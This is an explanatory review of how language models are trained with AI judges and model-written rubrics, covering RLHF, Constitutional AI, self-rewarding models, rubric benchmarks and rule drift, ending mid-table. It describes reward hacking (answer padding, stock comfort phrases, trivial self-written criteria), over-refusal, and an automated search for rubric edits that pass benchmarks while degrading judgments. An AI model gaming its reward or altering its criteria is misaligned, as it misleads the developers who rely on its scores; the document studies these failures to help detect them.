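# When AI systems judge their own outputs: rule drift, rigid rules, flawed or misaligned judges, and human grounding

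## How an AI system comes to grade its own work

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a vast collection of documents. In post-training, developers shape how it answers. The model writes answers, each answer gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores used to come from people, or from a program that had learned to imitate people's choices. Now they often come from another language model or from the model that wrote the answers. In some systems, a model also writes the grading criteria.

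Such a loop can run for a long time without a person reading any of its answers. Whether its scores still match what people value then depends on how developers set up the criteria and the judge beforehand.

### One turn of the loop

The loop starts with a *prompt*, such as a user's question. The model being trained, called the *policy*, answers it. A *judge*, meaning any model that scores or compares outputs, then grades the answer by one or more *criteria*. The judge may be a separate model or the policy itself. Finally, an *update* slightly changes the policy's internal numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely.

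A *rubric* is a list of criteria, often with weights. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* that the word comes from education. By their definition, a rubric states its criteria openly in ordinary language and splits quality into separate points on which different evaluators, working independently, can reach the same verdict.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, built a loop of this kind for questions in medicine and science. Their settings make a good worked example, here with an invented prompt: a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee. Before training begins, a strong model (GPT-4o, for the medical questions) reads the prompt together with a reference answer and writes a rubric. The real rubrics have 7 to 20 items, but four are enough to show the arithmetic:

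- The answer warns that ibuprofen taken with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding (essential, weight 1.0).
- The answer suggests asking a doctor or pharmacist about a safer painkiller (important, 0.7).
- The answer lists signs of bleeding to watch for (optional, 0.3).
- The answer avoids telling the patient to stop taking warfarin (a pitfall to avoid, 0.9).

The policy, a small model named Qwen2.5-7B, now writes 16 different answers. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, marks each item as met (1) or unmet (0) for each answer. The reward is the weight of the items that the answer meets, divided by the total weight:

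$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of item $j$ and $c_j$ is the judge's mark. An answer that meets every item except the list of warning signs scores 2.6 out of 2.9, or 0.90. Another answer calls ibuprofen fine for a few days, lists the warning signs and suggests no change to the warfarin. It scores 1.2 out of 2.9, or 0.41, although its main advice is dangerous.

The update then makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the average for the 16 answers, and less likely if it is below. Many systems also subtract a penalty when the policy moves far from the model it started as, which limits how much any one quirk in the scoring can change it. The whole step depends on the scores, so if the judge had missed the danger in the second answer, the update would have made the policy more likely to give that advice.

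Gunjal and colleagues also tried a looser version, in which the judge receives the whole rubric and returns one grade from 1 to 10. This gave the best results overall, but a developer can no longer tell which criterion produced the grade.

No person took part in that turn, and any human input came before or after it. The rubric was based on a reference answer, though in such datasets a stronger model may have written that answer. Afterwards, Gunjal and colleagues tested the trained policies on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations for which physicians wrote the rubrics. *Human grounding* is input that ties the judgments to people or facts outside the loop, such as human labels, human-written criteria or verified answers. In a *closed loop*, AI verdicts decide what changes and no new input comes from outside. Most real systems fall somewhere in between, and much of the method's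 history consists of developers removing human input one piece at a time.

### Human feedback and the constitution

The starting point is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became the usual way to train chatbots around 2022. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such picks, developers train a reward model, a network that outputs a single number for any answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, give the standard training objective. For a prompt $p$, a preferred answer $\tau^+$ and a rejected answer $\tau^-$, the reward model $R$ learns to minimise

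$$-\log \sigma\big(R(p,\tau^+) - R(p,\tau^-)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises above the rejected one's. Once trained, the reward model scores the policy's new answers. So even in RLHF a model does the grading during training, but it extends tens of thousands of human choices. The criteria mostly stay in the raters' heads.

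Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, removed one large block of those choices. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train an assistant to decline harmful requests without any human labels for harm. They replaced the labels with a *constitution*, a short set of general principles. A constitution covers every prompt, whereas a rubric usually covers one prompt or one kind of task.

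The first stage of Bai and colleagues' method works by critique and revision. A model trained with RLHF only to be helpful receives a harmful request, such as one for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and complies. The researchers then give it a prewritten instruction to identify what is harmful in its answer, and it replies that the break-in would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When instructed to rewrite the answer, it advises against the plan. They run this procedure four times per prompt, each time with a principle drawn at random from a set of 16, then train a fresh model on the revised answers mixed with ordinary helpful ones. They report that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but that the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers.

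The second stage replaces the human rater with a separate model. The model from the first stage writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and the separate model sees them as options A and B beside a principle, such as choosing the answer a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. The probabilities it assigns to A and B become the label. Bai and colleagues produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons this way, mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on both, and continued as in RLHF. They named the method reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. The name is now used more broadly, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, also applies it to systems that train the policy on the judge's score without a reward model in between.

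Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human harm labels. The comparison somewhat favored the new method, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, while the older harm labels came from raters who had rewarded evasion. Human labels are also an imperfect standard, since the older assistant learned its habit of refusing to engage from the people who rated it.

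People still wrote the principles, the worked examples that showed the models how to critique and compare, and 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and they supplied every label for helpfulness. Bai and colleagues describe their choice of principles as ad hoc and recommend that a wider group redo it.

### The policy as its own judge

In January 2024, about a year after Constitutional AI, Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University published *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, in which one model both writes answers and grades them. They started with Llama 2 70B and two small datasets: 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of grading. To make the grading examples, they had a model write evaluations and kept those whose ranking of answers matched a human ranking. They also wrote the grading criteria, which award an answer up to five points in total for qualities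 such as relevance, coverage and clarity.

After that, the model being trained (the policy) supplied its own training signal. A fixed model wrote new prompts. The policy wrote four answers to each prompt and graded each answer three times, and the system averaged the grades. The answers with the highest and lowest average grades formed a pair, and the policy trained on these pairs by direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The improved policy then wrote and graded the next batch of answers.

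Over three successive models, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4% on a public leaderboard that uses GPT-4 as the evaluator. The model also became a somewhat better judge, as its agreement with human rankings on held-out pairs rose from 78.7% to 81.7%. The grading examples had already raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%, so most of the judge's improvement came from human rankings, and about three points came from self-training. The wording of the criteria mattered even more. With another five-point scale, which described broad grades of quality, the same model's agreement fell from 65.1% to 26.6%.

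The experiment produced only small gains in mathematics and reasoning. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) later tried to fix this weakness by having the model judge each step of a solution. Yuan and colleagues ran no safety tests, and three rounds of training are too few to show whether a model trained this way would keep improving, level off or collapse.

### Rubrics written by models, and current practice

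In both of these designs people still wrote the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues had a model write them too, and the results explain why others followed. On a held-out part of HealthBench, a policy trained with rubrics that a model had written from reference answers scored 35.9%, against 34.8% with human-written rubrics. When the model wrote rubrics without the reference answers, the score dropped to 32.0%, an early sign that criteria from a model alone can miss things that people care about. A policy trained with a judge that used no rubric scored 23.9%. All four scores call for caution because a language model applied the test rubrics, although physicians wrote them.

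Later systems let the criteria change during training. In *EvoLM* (2026), one model writes a rubric for each question, and a judge with fixed parameters uses it to score the policy's answers. Training alternates between the policy and the rubric writer, which receives a reward when its criteria lead the judge to rank pairs of the policy's answers correctly. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) has the policy itself write a rubric and then an answer in one pass. Part of the policy's reward comes from meeting its own rubric and part from meeting an outside one. Setting the outside part to zero would make the model wholly self-supervised.

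Large developers have adopted much of this, usually in mixed forms. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, was already having its model judge open-ended answers in late 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), letting the model vote several times on each answer raised its average accuracy on a benchmark for judges from 87.0% to 89.6%. The company went further with *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), dropping the conventional reward model for tasks without a checkable answer. The model being trained now grades by rubrics, and it learns to grade and to answer in the same training. DeepSeek reports that this needs "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

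The Chinese developer Moonshot AI gave a more detailed account in *Kimi K2* (2025). For creative writing and other subjective tasks, the model compares its own answers in pairs using three sets of criteria: core rubrics that express the company's values, rubrics that forbid known tricks, and rubrics that human annotators wrote for particular tasks. The model is allowed to weigh most of these against its own leanings. To keep its judgments reliable, Moonshot continually retrains the model as a judge on tasks with verifiable answers, in the hope that skill at recognising a correct proof or a working program carries over to judging an essay. Moonshot does not report a separate measurement of that transfer. *AudioRSI* (2026), a paper on models that reason about sound, uses a simpler safeguard. Its reward gives equal weight to the model's verdict on its own reasoning and to whether the final answer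 is correct.

Anthropic still uses a constitution, and now for more than the 2022 procedure. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026) reports that the current text explains the reasons behind its principles, and that the company uses it to generate example conversations and rankings of answers. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that three kinds of training each lowered the rate of misaligned behaviour in its tests: training on documents about the constitution, on demonstrations of good answers to hard questions, and on a varied set of reinforcement-learning tasks.

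The table compares the main designs. Its last column lists the checks that researchers ran on the trained model or the judge.

| Design | Who writes the criteria | Who applies them | Who or what checks the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Mostly nobody; raters use their own judgment | Human raters, then a reward model that imitates them | Human raters |
| Constitutional AI, 2022 | Researchers (for harm); raters' own judgment (for helpfulness) | A model for harm, people for helpfulness | Crowdworkers |
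| Self-rewarding model, 2024 | Researchers | The policy | GPT-4, held-out human rankings, a small test in which the researchers compared answers |
| Model-written rubrics, 2025 | A stronger model, from reference answers | A separate model | Physicians' rubrics applied by a model; exam questions with known answers |
| Self-critique in Kimi K2, 2025 | The developer and its annotators | The policy | Tasks with verifiable answers |

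### Why developers use AI judges

Cost is the most obvious reason. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run in which the judge cost about $12. The run had 50 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, so the judge graded about 12,800 answers, each against about seven criteria. That is less than a tenth of a cent per answer, not counting the cost of the experts who wrote the criteria. An AI judge is also more expensive than the older kind of reward model. Liu and colleagues note that judges that write out their reasoning are slower than models that only output a number.

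Speed also matters because the policy changes at every step, so the loop constantly needs scores for new answers. Changing the objective is also quicker with an AI judge. Under RLHF, a developer who wants less preachy refusals has to collect new labels, while Bai and colleagues could rewrite a principle.

AI judges can also be more consistent than people, at least when the criteria are concrete. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to write research reports, attributes steadier scores across judging runs to well-defined rubric items. Gunjal and colleagues tested the same idea by pairing answers that practitioners had approved with deliberately damaged versions. Judges of every size picked the approved answer more often when they had a rubric, and small judges improved the most. But a consistent judge can still be inaccurate. If it has a fixed blind spot, it makes the same mistake thousands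 of times, whereas the mistakes of different human raters might partly cancel out.

Some tasks are hard for people to grade. Programs can check many answers in mathematics and code, but only where a known answer or a test exists. Long reports, and work beyond the skill of available raters, have neither an automatic check nor an inexpensive human judgment. Yuan and colleagues argue that models more capable than people will need feedback that is also better than people can give. Bai and colleagues made a related case for AI supervision, provided that the supervisor's ability grows with that of the model it supervises and that the supervisor stays aligned with what its developers intend. Alignment is the harder condition to verify, because people would have to check the supervisor on the tasks they cannot grade.

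### When the score and the quality come apart

The score that training raises is a *proxy reward*. It stands in for the quality people want, which nobody can fully specify. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward without improving the intended quality, or while harming it. This requires no intent, because the policy produces many variants and the update strengthens whichever ones score well, for whatever reason. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

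In 2022, Bai and colleagues found that when they trained too long against their reward model, the assistant became overly harsh towards people who sent harmful prompts, or added stock comfort such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies. The reward model had presumably rated such phrases as kind and harmless when they were used in moderation. They got better behaviour by rewriting principles to discourage overreaction, using many principles instead of one, and making the labels less extreme.

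A more common way for a model to raise its grade is to write longer answers. *RubricArmor* (2026) names padding and heavy formatting as frequent forms of reward hacking. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the average answer more than doubled in length from the first of the three models to the last. They could not tell how much of the gain in win rate came from length alone, though in a small blind comparison the researchers themselves also preferred the later models. A policy that writes its own criteria can raise its grade even more easily by writing a few trivial criteria and meeting them all, as *Think-with-Rubrics* describes.

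One way to check for the problem is to regrade the answers with a judge that had no part in training. *Autorubric* reports such a test, which suggested real improvement but was inconclusive because it used newly generated answers as well as a new judge.

### Four questions about any such loop

A high score for the warfarin answer can mislead in four different ways, and the remedies differ.

The criteria themselves may be wrong. The four-item rubric omits kidney disease, which would also make ibuprofen risky, so even a judge that applied the rubric perfectly would pass an answer that ignored that risk.

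In systems such as *EvoLM*, the grading criteria change by design. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, warn that the criteria can drift when rubrics and policy change together. A criterion's wording can also stay fixed while its meaning changes. For example, "warns about bleeding" might gradually come to cover any answer that contains the word "bleeding".

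A judge can apply its grading rules too literally. If a patient writes that heavy bleeding has already begun, the best answer is to send the patient to an emergency department at once. Such a judge would still take off points because the answer doesn't suggest a safer painkiller.

The judge may also fail to apply the rules faithfully. It may misread an answer, rate answers from its own model family too highly, or return verdicts that serve an aim its developers never intended. These cases can look alike from the outside because each produces a plausible number between 0 and 1. Improving the rubric does little if the judge disregards it, and a faithful judge will still apply every item of a bad rubric.

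## Why criteria an AI writes for itself can differ from what people value

The warfarin rubric left out kidney disease. A model could easily leave it out because the patient asked about a sore knee and a blood thinner and never mentioned kidneys, but a good pharmacist would ask about them anyway. Further training would not reveal the omission, because every step would score answers by the same four items.

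The general worry about AI-written criteria is that such gaps are common and that the loop has no means of finding them. As an argument, it goes like this:

1. Written criteria never capture everything that people want from an answer.
2. People notice the missing part when they react to real answers.
3. A closed loop contains no such reactions.
4. Agreement inside the loop, between a model's rubrics or between its verdicts, therefore cannot reveal that the criteria are wrong.

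If all of this holds, an AI that judges its own outputs could give rising scores and consistent verdicts for months while its answers moved away from what people value. The evidence supports a weaker version of this argument, in which people can foresee part of what the AI's criteria leave out and models already encode some of it.

### Even good criteria are incomplete

In *PanCanBench*, Zhao, Damle and colleagues (2026) collected 282 questions that patients and caregivers had asked a pancreatic cancer helpline. Doctors training as cancer specialists wrote 3,130 criteria for judging the answers. OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the 22 models tested, at 82.3%, but made factual errors more often than OpenAI's GPT models. A doctor can list the facts an answer should contain and a few mistakes to avoid, but not every possible mistake. For example, one small model described the chemotherapy drug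 Abraxane as a targeted therapy. Zhao and colleagues ran a separate fact check because rubrics often miss such errors.

The criteria a model writes can also leave out information it uses when judging without them. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) had the open model GPT-OSS-120B choose the better of two answers on three standard test sets. Its average accuracy was 87.0% without a rubric, but 78.5% when it first wrote a rubric and then judged by it.

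An incomplete rubric can still be useful. Gunjal and colleagues got much better results training with model-written rubrics than with a judge that had no rubric. The harm depends on what the rubric leaves out and how strongly training optimizes for what it includes.

### People change their criteria when they see answers

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine industry practitioners use a tool called EvalGen to build automatic checks for a language model's output. In EvalGen, GPT-4 suggests criteria, the user edits them and grades some outputs with a thumbs up or down, and the tool picks the checks that best match those grades. In the sample task, a model had to pick out up to three well-known people or other entities from each of 100 tweets and describe each in a sentence. Participants had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud as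 they worked.

The participants needed criteria to grade answers, but they also worked out their criteria by grading. Five of the nine wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them first rejected any answer in which some entity was not a proper noun, but later decided it was enough if most were. Another participant said of such decisions, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

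Every participant wanted no hashtags in the output, but they didn't all mean the same thing. One wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. The tool gave both the same check, which looked for the hashtag character and suited only the second person. The first worked out what the rule should have been after grading several answers.

Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*, but here people revise their standards knowingly, which is different from a rule's meaning shifting unnoticed. The study was small, and participants worked briefly on a task most of them had not chosen. Their criteria might have settled with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt this because the revisions depended on the particular answers. They compare the process to a court, where new cases keep reopening old standards. Their argument is reasonable,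 but they did not test it.

The two participants in the proper-noun case may have discovered what they really wanted, but they may also have lowered their standard to what the model could manage. People's reactions are evidence of what they value, but the model's answers can influence those reactions.

In a later study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) tested whether models react to answers as people do. They recruited ten experts (five dietitians and five mathematics teachers) and ten people who had used such experts' services. The participants wrote criteria for three tasks in their field, then read three AI answers to each task and revised their criteria. Five language models followed the same two steps.

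People added criteria for what was wrong or missing. When an answer recommended diets that a dietitian considered harmful, the dietitian added a rule against them. The models mostly wrote criteria that described what the answers already contained. One dietitian had asked from the start for a breakfast cereal's sugar content, while a model added a similar criterion only after an answer had mentioned it. Using criteria like these in the next round of training would reward the policy for what it already does.

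On some points, the models' criteria were the opposite of what the experts wanted. For example, a teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step so that the student could try the next one, but a model wrote a criterion calling for a breakdown of all the next steps.

The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, and Szymanski and colleagues gave them deliberately simple instructions, so newer models with better prompts would probably find more faults. After reading the answers, the experts and lay users, like the models, added criteria that matched features they had just seen, such as bullet points and an encouraging tone.

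### What people can foresee and models miss

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, March 2026), the largest direct comparison, complicates the second step of the argument because its annotators wrote their criteria from the prompt alone. It contains 1,147 pairs of answers, each with a human verdict on which answer is better. For each prompt, annotators wrote a rubric of 2 to 10 yes-or-no items. Each judge then chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, and with the human-written rubric. For four of the seven judges, the table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge agreed with the human verdict. Guessing would score 50%.

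| Judge | No rubric | Self-written rubric | Human-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Across all seven judges, human-written rubrics beat self-written ones by about 26 points on average. Each judge was tested with both kinds of rubric, so the difference comes from the criteria. The gap was widest on safety. With one rubric-writing method and Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, accuracy on safety pairs was 25.3% with the model's own rubrics and 91.3% with human-written ones.

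Zhang and colleagues also compared the rubrics item by item. *Recall* is the share of human-written criteria that a model's rubric also contains. It ranged from 26% to 54% across five rubric-writing methods, and the method with the highest recall started from general criteria that people had chosen. The *hallucination rate* is the share of the model's criteria that match nothing in the human rubric, and it ranged from 54% to 76%. These unmatched criteria can still be sensible, since annotators don't think of everything. *SoK* (2026), a review of automated grading for legal answers, argues for treating an expert's rubric as a reference and not as the only right answer. Low recall is more worrying, because the human-written criteria were the ones that led judges to the right verdict.

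One of the prompts reads "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". It gives no interest rate, so nobody can answer it as written. The human rubric requires the model to notice the missing rate, avoid calculating from a guess and ask the user for the figure. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic. A judge using this rubric accepted an answer that assumed a rate of 3% and rejected the one that asked for the rate. The user didn't ask to be told about missing information, but most people would want that.

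#### How far to trust the gap

Zhang and colleagues deliberately picked hard pairs. They looked for prompts with several requirements, plausible answers with flawed reasoning, and pairs in which the worse answer was much longer, better formatted or more confident. This explains how some judges without a rubric could score below chance. It also means the 26 points don't apply to everyday answers, on which judges do far better.

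The way Zhang and colleagues selected their pairs matters less for training than it first seems. Training is a search for answers that score well, and long, polished, confident answers are among the first it finds. A policy under training may therefore produce more and more pairs like theirs.

The human rubrics might also favour the human verdicts. The annotators hadn't seen the answers, which rules out the most obvious way this could happen, though the team did check some rubrics against other model answers to make sure they could be used to separate good answers from bad. Good judges using the human rubrics still reached the wrong verdict on about one pair in six, so it's unlikely that anyone wrote the rubrics to fit the verdicts. But the annotators and the people who gave the verdicts may like the same things, in which case part of the gap measures agreement between two similar groups.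 New verdicts from a different population would help to settle this.

*RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) found a similar pattern with rubrics written by physicians. In the study, Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, wrote rubrics for health and research questions. It missed 56% of the human-written criteria, according to an automatic measure of similarity. In one question, a woman in labour at a rural clinic without a surgical unit asks what to do if complications arise. The physicians' rubric took off points for recommending manoeuvres that a woman in labour could not perform on herself. The model's rubric covered urgency and transfer to a hospital but had no criterion that specific.

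People can supply some missing criteria before they see any answers, because they know from experience what a given kind of question is usually for. For example, they can tell that a question about savings lacks an interest rate. They discover other criteria when they look at answers. A loop without people can miss both kinds of criteria.

Sun and colleagues showed that human preferences between answers can largely replace human-written criteria. They used about 36,600 prompts from HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which people had chosen between two answers. A model proposed criteria to distinguish the preferred answer from the other, and the system learned which criteria predicted the human choices. On RubricBench, with the same judge, self-written rubrics reached 59.0%, these learned criteria 82.8% and human-written rubrics 83.1%.

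Some of that success may reflect a close match between training and test data, since RubricBench draws partly on HelpSteer3. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping text, but the preferences in HelpSteer3 could still carry over. Although the two kinds of rubric had similar totals, on 27% of the pairs one led to the right verdict and the other to the wrong one.

### What agreement inside the loop can show

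Developers often try to improve a judgment by repeating it. They ask for several rubrics or several verdicts and take the average. Suppose that every rubric a model writes misjudges a certain kind of answer by the same amount $b$, and that each rubric also adds a random error of its own, with variance $\sigma^2$. The average over $n$ rubrics then has an expected squared error of

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

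Adding rubrics shrinks the random part but doesn't change the shared part, $b$. A developer who checks only whether repeated averages agree would see steady improvement, even if $b$ were large.

The RubricBench results are consistent with this. Using more self-written rubrics did not improve scores. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four and 46.8% with 32, and Gemini 3 Flash stayed near 57% however many it used. With human-written criteria, Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% using two chosen at random and 85.3% using eight.

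A model that starts from the wrong criteria may not correct them by thinking longer. A person can sometimes correct mistaken values by noticing that two of them conflict, but this doesn't work if the mistaken values are consistent with each other. A model that takes the savings question as a request for a number can check its rubric many times and find each item clear, relevant and consistent with the rest. When Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash refine its rubrics repeatedly, accuracy went from 58.0% to 58.6% and then to 58.2%.

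Refinement worked better when it had something to check against. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, collect sample answers from a strong model and a much weaker one before they finalise a rubric. For each criterion $c$ they compute

$$e(c) = \text{pass rate of the strong model} - \text{pass rate of the weak model}$$

and drop the criterion if $e(c)$ falls below $-0.10$, since a criterion that the weaker model meets more often probably rewards the wrong thing. The system also writes answers that try to satisfy the current rubric, has a separate reviewer look for their faults without seeing the rubric, and turns those faults into new criteria. The first round of this raised agreement with experts' rubrics by 11.9%, and a second round added 5.1%.

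The knowledge that one model is better than the other comes from outside the rubric, and it guides how the rubric is refined. But if stronger models are also better at sounding authoritative, a criterion that rewards an authoritative tone will easily pass the test.

Comparing rubrics from different models can also expose some errors. Chen and colleagues report that rubrics from one model tend to agree with each other but differ widely from those of other models. A developer who sees only one model's rubrics might mistake their agreement for accuracy. Adding a second model's rubrics would show that the models disagree, but not which one is right, and it would not expose a requirement that both miss.

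### Why the gap matters more for training than for ranking

Zhao and colleagues also had GPT-5 write rubrics for the helpline questions, using the same guidelines and sample answers that the oncology fellows had received. The 22 models scored 17.9 points higher on average under the AI-written rubrics than under the fellows' rubrics, and the top score reached 95.2%. Some of this difference may come from the procedure, since the team merged separate lists from two fellows into each human rubric, while GPT-5 alone wrote the others.

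The order of the models hardly changed, with 18 of the 22 moving by at most one place. For someone who only wants to know which model is best, the AI-written rubrics would have done nearly as well, at much lower cost.

If every answer gained exactly 17.9 points, training under Gunjal and colleagues' method would not change, because the update depends only on how each answer compares with the average for its prompt. But the criteria behind the higher scores can still cause problems. An easy criterion that every answer meets does not help the update distinguish better answers from worse ones, and if the rubric lacks a demanding criterion, an answer can ignore that point without lowering its score.

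Gaps in the criteria tend to matter less when ranking models. A model that does well on the listed points usually does well on unlisted ones too, because both depend on general ability. Training weakens that connection because it compares answers from a single model and strengthens whichever do best on the list, thousands of times. If a longer passage on bleeding risks, a listed point, leaves no room for an unlisted question about the patient's kidneys, the model learns to drop the question.

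A ranking of models also averages over hundreds of questions, whereas training depends on the order of answers to each question. AI-written and expert rubrics agree much less on these single-question rankings. Tkachenko and colleagues ranked eight models' answers to each question under both kinds of rubric and measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. The correlation averaged 0.43 over four benchmarks and was 0.39 for HealthBench. Rubrics by two different experts would presumably also disagree somewhat, so not all of the shortfall is due to the model.

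### The case for AI-written criteria

A closed loop lacks new human reactions, but the model has already learned from many old ones in its training text, where people complain, review products, correct essays and argue about advice. In Shankar and colleagues' study, eight of the nine participants were pleased to find that GPT-4's suggestions reflected the criteria they wanted, and one said the suggestions cured writer's block. For familiar tasks, this stored knowledge may be enough. It is less likely to cover the unusual answers that a policy produces during training, since nobody has reacted to those yet.

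Human judgment is also an unreliable standard. When two oncology fellows applied the same helpline rubrics to the same answers, their agreement was 0.518 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5 agreed with the fellows about as well, at 0.528. So a model can replace a doctor at applying these criteria without much loss in consistency. The comparison doesn't cover writing the criteria, because the doctors had already decided what to look for.

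In some tests, AI feedback has matched or beaten human feedback, as with Bai and colleagues' harmlessness labels and the rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues had a model write from reference answers. More recently, Tkachenko and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on AI-written rubrics and tested it on 500 new health questions with criteria written by physicians. It scored 20.5% higher than before training. On RubricBench, however, the same method of writing rubrics reached only 59.8%, about the level of other AI-written rubrics. These results can both be true because most of the criteria a model lists for an ordinary health question are useful, and a small model can improve a lot by learning to meet them, but RubricBench's hard pairs depend on the few criteria that the list lacks.

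The method also had some human help, since it received physicians' sample answers to the health questions. Tkachenko and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the physicians' own rubrics, so the experiment can't show how much better that would have been. They recommend that experts always review the rubrics the system writes.

A small amount of human input seems to help a lot. In Dhole's experiment, the model saw human-written rubrics for similar questions before writing its own, so the method didn't require a person to write anything for the new question. The share of human-written criteria the model missed fell from 56% to 41%, though it also repeated itself more.

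In *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), financial experts write general guidance on matters such as acceptable evidence and how to allot points. Models turn it into criteria for 200 recurring types of task, and the experts screen the results. For a new question, one model researches the correct figures and writes the rubric, and a model from another company checks every source and calculation. Lee and colleagues then measured what share of the experts' own criteria appeared in the rubric with the same expected answer. On three finance benchmarks, the shares were 61%, 41% and 81%, compared with 33%, 33% and 46% when they simply asked the writing model for a rubric.

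Only some of the improvement comes from human guidance. On the first benchmark, coverage fell to 56% without the bank of task criteria and to 42% without the reviews, which AI models carry out under the experts' instructions. Much of the gain therefore came from checking facts, which is easier to automate in finance than in a field like counselling.

Three analysts who worked with the team compared these rubrics with the experts' originals for 45 questions, without knowing which was which. Each preferred the AI-written rubrics overall, but they disagreed about how much detail a rubric should have and found faults, including missing steps and too many points for minor matters. Lee and colleagues used the rubrics only to grade finished answers, not to train a model, so their results don't show how well the rubrics would measure quality if a model were trained to score highly on them.

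## How rules change while appearing to stay the same

A rubric can stop working after experts have approved it. For example, one item in the warfarin rubric requires a warning about bleeding. A developer, or a program that improves rubrics, might reword it, perhaps to favour brief warnings. The developer might replace the judge with a newer model that accepts "check with your doctor" as a warning. Or the policy might learn to end every medical answer with a stock sentence containing the word "bleeding", which the judge accepts.

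Each of these is a form of *rule drift*, in which criteria move away from their original intent, either in what they say or in how they work in practice. Each is easy to miss because the edited rubric may still pass its tests, the new judge works from the same text, and the policy's scores go up. A check that catches one of these changes can miss another.

### Edits that pass the test

Developers often test a revised rubric on a benchmark, a set of answer pairs for which people have already chosen the better answer. They then use the rubric on other kinds of prompts. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, showed that a revised rubric can pass the benchmark and still do much worse on the prompts it is meant for. They call this rubric-induced preference drift and define it by two conditions. Let $A(R)$ be the share of pairs on which a judge using rubric $R$ agrees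 with the human choice. A change from $R$ to $R'$ causes drift if

$$A_{\text{bench}}(R') \ge A_{\text{bench}}(R) - \epsilon$$

$$A_{\text{target}}(R') < A_{\text{target}}(R) - \tau$$

Here "target" means the prompts the developer will use the rubric on, $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance, and $\tau$ is the smallest loss that counts. The judge and the answers stay the same, so any difference comes from the rubric's wording.

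Ding and colleagues searched automatically for such rubrics. The search rewrote a standard rubric many times, kept the versions that did at least as well on benchmark samples, and chose the one that agreed least with people on target samples. With Qwen3-14B as judge, the worst case was a harmlessness rubric. Its agreement with people rose from 68.6% to 70.6% on the benchmark but fell from 82.6% to 54.7% on the target, a loss of 27.9 points that left it close to chance. For helpfulness, the largest loss was 9.5 points. The same harmlessness rubric also lowered agreement for two other judges, Gemma-3-27B and DeepSeek-V3, by about 22 and 19 points.

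The altered rubrics look reasonable. One favours direct answers and penalises context that the user didn't request. Another affected the verdict on a harmless question, "Do you cheat when playing games?" The human label favoured an answer that explained why cheating is unfair, but under the altered rubric the judge preferred a bare denial because it engaged less with the subject. When Ding and colleagues ran blind comparisons of the rubrics themselves, both AI evaluators and human reviewers tended to prefer the altered versions to the originals. Reading a rubric therefore does little to protect against this, because the fault is in how much weight each consideration gets, which only becomes visible when a judge applies the rubric to particular answers.

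The table shows the judge's percentage agreement with human choices on four target sets. In the second column of figures, the program tried to improve the rubric on the benchmark alone, which is the closest of the conditions to ordinary refinement.

| Target set | Original rubric | Refined on the benchmark only | Altered by the search | Altered, three judges voting | Altered, second benchmark required |
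|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, real-world questions | 61.9 | 60.4 | 52.4 | 56.1 | 57.6 |
| Helpfulness, creative writing | 59.1 | 58.2 | 54.5 | 55.0 | 56.6 |
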